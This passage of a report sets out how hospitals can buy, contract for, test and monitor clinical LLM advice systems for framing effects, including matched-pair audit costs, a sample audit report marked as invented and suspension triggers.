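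Changes to the health IT certification rule would cover some of these tools, and new legislation could cover others. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Such a framework could include the same matched-pair test.

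Neither approach would cover a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on a personal phone. A hospital can set rules for its staff and choose which products to buy, so it can ask for framing results even where no regulator does.

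## What hospitals could require and monitor

A hospital that wants to know whether wording affects its system's advice will probably have to run a framing test itself or ask the vendor for one. The main US guidance for hospitals covers accuracy, bias and monitoring in general terms but does not include such a test. Hospitals can add one to the checks they already make when they buy software, install updates and investigate safety problems.

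### How many hospitals test AI locally

Hospitals have adopted LLMs quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a national survey of 2,203 hospitals. In 2025, 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier, and 54% used some form of AI for clinical decision support. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% had at least one tool from a company other than their electronic health record vendor.

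The best national figures on local testing are for predictive AI, such as models that estimate a patient's risk of readmission. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports them for hospitals that used such models in 2024.

| Check | Hospitals that did it for any of their models | Hospitals that did it for all or most |
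|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Other publications give lower figures. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites research in which 61% of hospitals evaluated accuracy locally and 44% evaluated bias. These are close to Chang and colleagues' 2023 figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models (63% and 44%), so different cutoffs may explain the lower figures.

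A smaller survey covers AI tools that health systems buy from other companies. It included only 25 executives, and 92% of organizations said they evaluate these tools before use (UPMC Enterprises, 2026). Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that their methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots. None of these percentages measures how many hospitals test for framing effects, because a hospital could check a model's accuracy and its performance across patient groups without rewording a case.

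### What current guidance and certification cover

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, jointly published guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. It recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. It also recommends more frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions than for administrative tools. The guidance does not mention framing effects, such as those of survival or mortality wording.

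CHAI's more technical advice has the same gap. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for clinical decision support, which CHAI (2025) released that December, includes tests of accuracy, invented facts and differences between patient groups. Its closest equivalents to a framing test are a stress test with confusing or incomplete questions and a comparison of prompt designs, but neither requires two versions of a case with the same facts.

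In May 2026, CHAI (2026) released eight governance playbooks on topics such as risk assessment and vendor management. The following week, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems, not individual AI products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). In August, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* that Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to earn it. Published descriptions of the playbooks and the certification do not list a framing test.

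Another organization, URAC, awarded its first health care AI accreditations the same month (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). A certificate may show that an organization manages AI carefully, but a hospital still needs test results for the product it plans to use.

### Before purchase: questions and evidence

A hypothetical 400-bed hospital wants to buy an LLM to advise its surgeons on whether to operate. Its purchasing team could send each vendor the following questions.

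| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which treatment decisions did you test? | A list of decisions, with the number of cases for each |
| Does the advice change between survival and mortality wording? | Net shifts for "yes" and "no", category change and same-wording disagreement, with confidence intervals and a dated record of the margin |
| Does the advice change when the facts change? | Results for clearly better and clearly worse treatments, in both wordings |
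| What happens to our text before it reaches the model? | A description of the instructions, document search and any rewriting, with examples of rewritten figures beside their sources |
| How does the screen show outcomes? | Screenshots of advice that includes survival, mortality and relative figures |
| Which LLM do you use, and who can change it? | The version number, a change log and the LLM supplier's terms for giving notice |
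| Can we test the product ourselves? | An account on a separate copy with the same settings and full query logs |

A high accuracy score does not rule out framing effects. If the vendor has never run a matched-pair test, the hospital can ask for one before signing or plan to do all the testing itself.

The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, recommends asking whether a vendor has a plan for monitoring the tool, updating it and communicating with users. The plan matters because a good result on a framing test applies only to the version the vendor tested.

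### Contract terms

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group that advises the US government, provides sample contract language in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The clause on updates requires the vendor to give 30 days' notice and put each update into the hospital's test environment before release. The hospital may delay or reject an update that fails its checks, and the vendor must help restore the previous version if performance gets worse. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* also lists access to performance data and the right to approve significant changes to the algorithm.

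These terms need some additions for a framing audit, including a broader definition of an update. The contract could say:

> The vendor will give 30 days' notice before changing the language model, its instructions, its document search or the display of outcome figures. The hospital may test each change in a separate copy of the product and may refuse any version that exceeds the agreed limits. The vendor will not use the hospital's test cases to train or adjust a model. The hospital may share its test results with other hospitals and patient safety organizations.

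The last sentence is important because the Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample confidentiality clause covers "performance benchmarks". Without an exception, a hospital that found a framing effect might not be free to warn others.

The ban on training with test cases also saves money. If the vendor cannot adjust the product to the cases, the hospital can reuse many of them after an update instead of writing a whole new set. It should still replace some each time in case the vendor accidentally trains on them.

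### A local test before anyone sees the advice

A vendor's results may not hold for a hospital with different patients and records. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a sepsis model from the record software company Epic. In an outside evaluation, the model scored 0.63, far below its advertised performance, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An LLM's response to wording could also differ between a vendor's tidy test cases and a surgeon's abbreviated notes.

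The hypothetical hospital writes 384 matched pairs from its own surgical cases, enough for a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if the system's answer changes with the wording in a quarter of the pairs. It runs both wordings of each case three times, for 2,304 queries. It also writes control versions of 100 of the cases, in which surgery is clearly better or clearly worse, and runs each control once in each wording. The costs below assume five cents per query and $150 per hour of a clinician's time.

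| Task | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the matched pairs | 384 × 2 × 3 = 2,304 queries | $115 |
| Run the controls | 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 queries | $20 |
| Check the pairs | 2 clinicians × 15 minutes × 384 pairs = 192 hours | $28,800 |
| Score the replies | 2 clinicians × 1 minute × 2,704 replies = 90 hours | $13,500 |

The total is about $42,400, nearly all of it for clinicians' time. If another LLM scored the replies and the clinicians checked a tenth of them, the clinicians would spend 9 hours on scoring instead of 90, and the total would fall to about $30,300. Both figures leave out the time to write the cases and cover only one type of decision. Splitting the 384 cases among four types would roughly double the margin of error for each.

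The hospital then runs the product in silent mode, in which it generates advice on current patients but their clinicians do not see the advice. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) places a "prospective, silent evaluation" before the first small pilot. For a framing audit, silent mode adds real queries to the cases the auditors wrote.

Silent mode is straightforward for software that runs automatically, such as a program that processes every new referral. It is harder for an LLM that runs only when asked a question, because clinicians have little reason to type one if they won't see the answer. The hospital could ask a few surgeons to write down the question they would have asked about each patient. For each question that contains an outcome figure, an analyst would write a copy with the opposite wording, then run the original twice and the copy once.

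The hospital also needs a plan for urgent findings. If the silent system flags a dangerous drug interaction, for example, a clinician outside the treating team should review the output the same day and call the ward if the warning is correct. Silent mode cannot show how surgeons would respond to the advice, so the hospital should run a small pilot afterward.

### Templates that show survival and mortality together

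Before the pilot, the hospital sets up a standard display for outcome figures. For the pancreatic cyst case used earlier, it would look like this.

| Of 100 similar patients | Surgery now | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| At 30 days | 95 alive, 5 dead | 100 alive, 0 dead |
| At five years | 74 alive, 26 dead | 69 alive, 31 dead |

Every display should use the same group size, the same dates for each treatment and the same order. Ordinary software should fill in the numbers from the registry or trial so the LLM cannot miscopy them. The hospital can use the same template in referral letters and clinic notes, which would put both figures into the text the system later receives.

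Even if a template controls the table, the LLM might write "surgery carries a 5% mortality" in the paragraph below it, so someone should check a sample of replies for figures that give only one side, such as mortality without survival.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that major updates sometimes reset customized settings to the vendor's defaults. After each update, the hospital should confirm that the template is still on and that the system's instructions have not changed.

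### A sample audit report

The hospital's committee needs a short report that it can use to make a decision. All the figures in this example are invented.

> This framing audit tested whether survival or mortality wording changes the advice that version 3.2 of the surgical advice system gives on whether to operate. We ran 384 cases from this hospital three times in each wording. Two clinicians checked every pair of cases and scored the replies without knowing which wording had produced them. The surgical department set the limits before the test.

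| Measure | Result (95% interval) | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends surgery | 51.9% with survival wording, 50.3% with mortality wording; net shift 1.6 points (−0.4 to 3.6) | Within 5 points | Pass |
| Advises against surgery | 18.6% with survival wording, 19.6% with mortality wording; net shift −1.0 point (−2.4 to 0.3) | Within 5 points | Pass |
| Category change beyond same-wording disagreement | 9% minus 7%; excess 2 points (0.8 to 3.2) | No more than 5 points | Pass |
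| Response to changed facts, survival wording | 86 points (79 to 93) | At least 50 points | Pass |
| Response to changed facts, mortality wording | 81 points (73 to 89) | At least 50 points | Pass |
| Correct advice in 60 cases with an agreed best treatment | 55 with survival wording, 54 with mortality wording | At least 51 with each | Pass |
| Display | 22 of 200 replies gave a death rate without the survival rate | None | Fail |

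> In silent mode, the advice changed category in 12 of 150 real queries (8%) when the wording changed and in 9 (6%) when it did not. The test did not cover relative risks, patients' messages, scanned letters or follow-up questions. After the vendor corrects the display, the hospital will start a three-month pilot in one surgical clinic, using typed notes only. It will repeat the test if the model, instructions, document search or display changes. The chief of surgery is responsible, and the next review is at the end of the pilot.

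The report separates the system's advice from its display because the two faults need different repairs.

### Monthly checks once the system is in use

Each month, an analyst draws 100 recent queries that contain an outcome figure and removes the patients' identifying details. The analyst rewrites each figure in the opposite wording, and a clinician checks the result. The system then receives the original twice and the reworded copy once, in separate sessions. Both versions have to run at the same time so that a system update between runs isn't mistaken for a framing effect.

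Many queries may already give both survivors and deaths if clinicians copy from the hospital's templates. Such statements have no opposite wording, but the analyst can reverse the order of the two figures in a separate test.

The hospital needs a threshold that catches real problems without constant false alarms. Suppose it uses the 8% rate of category changes from silent mode as its baseline and investigates whenever at least 15 of the 100 pairs change category.

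| True rate of category change | Chance that a month's sample triggers an investigation |
|---|---|
| 8% (no change) | 1% |
| 15% | 54% |
| 20% | 92% |

The threshold would rarely cause a false alarm and would usually catch a large increase in the first month. A smaller increase might take several months to show up, so the hospital should also combine each quarter's 300 pairs to calculate the net shifts. Clinicians should review every direct reversal, however few there are.

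The analyst first compares the two replies to the original wording. If they disagree more often than before, the system has become less stable in general. If only the replies to opposite wordings disagree more often, the analyst looks for a recent change in the model, its instructions or the documents it retrieves.

The 300 queries cost about $15 a month. A clinician would need about 8 hours to check the pairs, at five minutes per pair, and another 5 hours to score the replies. Five minutes may be enough because the cases are real and only one statement in each is new.

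### Reports from staff

Clinicians should be able to report contradictory advice from within the product. A report should automatically include the question, the reply, the time and the software version, because staff are unlikely to remember the exact wording later.

Such reports will be rare, because a surgeon normally sees only one answer about a patient. Clinicians are most likely to notice a contradiction when two of them ask about the same patient, perhaps before a case meeting. A month without reports is therefore no evidence that the advice is consistent, so the hospital also needs the monthly reruns.

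The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals treat unsafe AI recommendations as patient safety events, even if they harmed nobody, and share the details confidentially with an independent organization. One way to share them became available in August 2026, when the patient safety organization ECRI extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). If several hospitals using the same product report the same contradiction, the vendor can no longer attribute it to one hospital's settings.

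### Who is responsible and when to suspend the system

In Chang and colleagues' survey, 74% of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four groups. Hospitals can draw on the expertise of several groups, but they still need to make one person or group responsible for each task.

| Task | Owner | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Get the vendor's evidence and negotiate the contract | Head of purchasing | Before signing |
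| Set the margin and approve the cases | Head of the clinical department | Before the local test |
| Maintain the templates | Clinical informatics lead | Before the pilot and after every update |
| Run the monthly sample | Quality department | Every month |
| Retest a new version | Quality department | Before the version reaches clinicians |
| Review staff reports | Patient safety officer | Within one working day |
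| Suspend and restart the system | Chief medical officer | When a trigger occurs |

The hospital should write down the triggers for suspension in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. It could suspend treatment advice if any of these things happened:

- The vendor changed the model without notice.
- A retest or quarterly check put the whole interval for a net shift outside the margin.
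- The system reversed its advice in a case with one clearly better treatment, and the wrong answer reached a clinician.
- The monthly sample crossed the threshold, and the quality department could not find and correct the cause within two weeks.

The patient safety officer should be able to suspend the advice immediately if the chief medical officer is unavailable. Other functions, such as searching the record, can stay on if they do not depend on the faulty part. The hospital should restart the advice only after the system passes a new test, and should tell clinicians who recently used the system which decisions may need review.

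Urgent security updates need a different procedure. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests 72 hours' notice for them, which is too little time to score a full retest. The hospital could install an urgent update after running 100 pairs, then complete the full retest within 30 days.

### Hospitals without data staff

About half of the hospitals in Richwine and colleagues' survey had fewer than 100 beds. Many of these could not spare 280 hours of clinicians' time for a test. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) says the Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance may be "aspirational" for many hospitals, because small ones are more likely to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission's leaders designed the later certification to suit small rural clinics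 as well as large health systems, but hospitals would still need staff to run a test.

The problem may be greater with LLMs than with older AI. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8.2 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI but no less likely to use generative AI. Chang and colleagues found that these hospitals were also less likely to report testing their predictive models locally. LLMs may therefore be reaching hospitals with little experience testing AI.

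A quick test by hand is a poor substitute. If a doctor tries ten matched pairs on a system that gives a different answer 7% of the time even when the wording stays the same, there is a 52% chance that at least one pair will produce different answers even if framing has no effect.

Sharing the work is more practical. If ten hospitals each wrote 40 cases, they would have 400, and checking them would take each hospital 20 hours instead of 192. CHAI suggests that community health centers explore shared services with their peers. The Maryland Health Care Commission (2025) lists networks that a hospital might approach, including the Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network (TRAIN), which aims to put principles for responsible AI into practice.

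A university hospital or state hospital association could also run a regional testing service. It would keep the cases private, test each new version of a product once and send the results to every member. If ten hospitals used the same product and split the cost of a $42,400 test, each would pay $4,240. The service should charge hospitals instead of vendors, so that it has no financial reason to pass a product.

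Shared results may not apply to every hospital, because two hospitals may use the same product with different instructions or document collections, and their staff may write notes differently. Each hospital could run about 50 of the shared pairs on its own system to look for a large discrepancy. If advice changed in 8% of those pairs, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, so this check could find a serious local fault but could not replace the main test.

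A small hospital may also have little bargaining power over its contract. Several hospitals could ask for the same terms together, or a larger partner could include them in its own agreement. Until a small hospital has test results that apply to its system, it can turn off treatment recommendations and use the product only to find guidelines and display outcome figures in the two-sided template.
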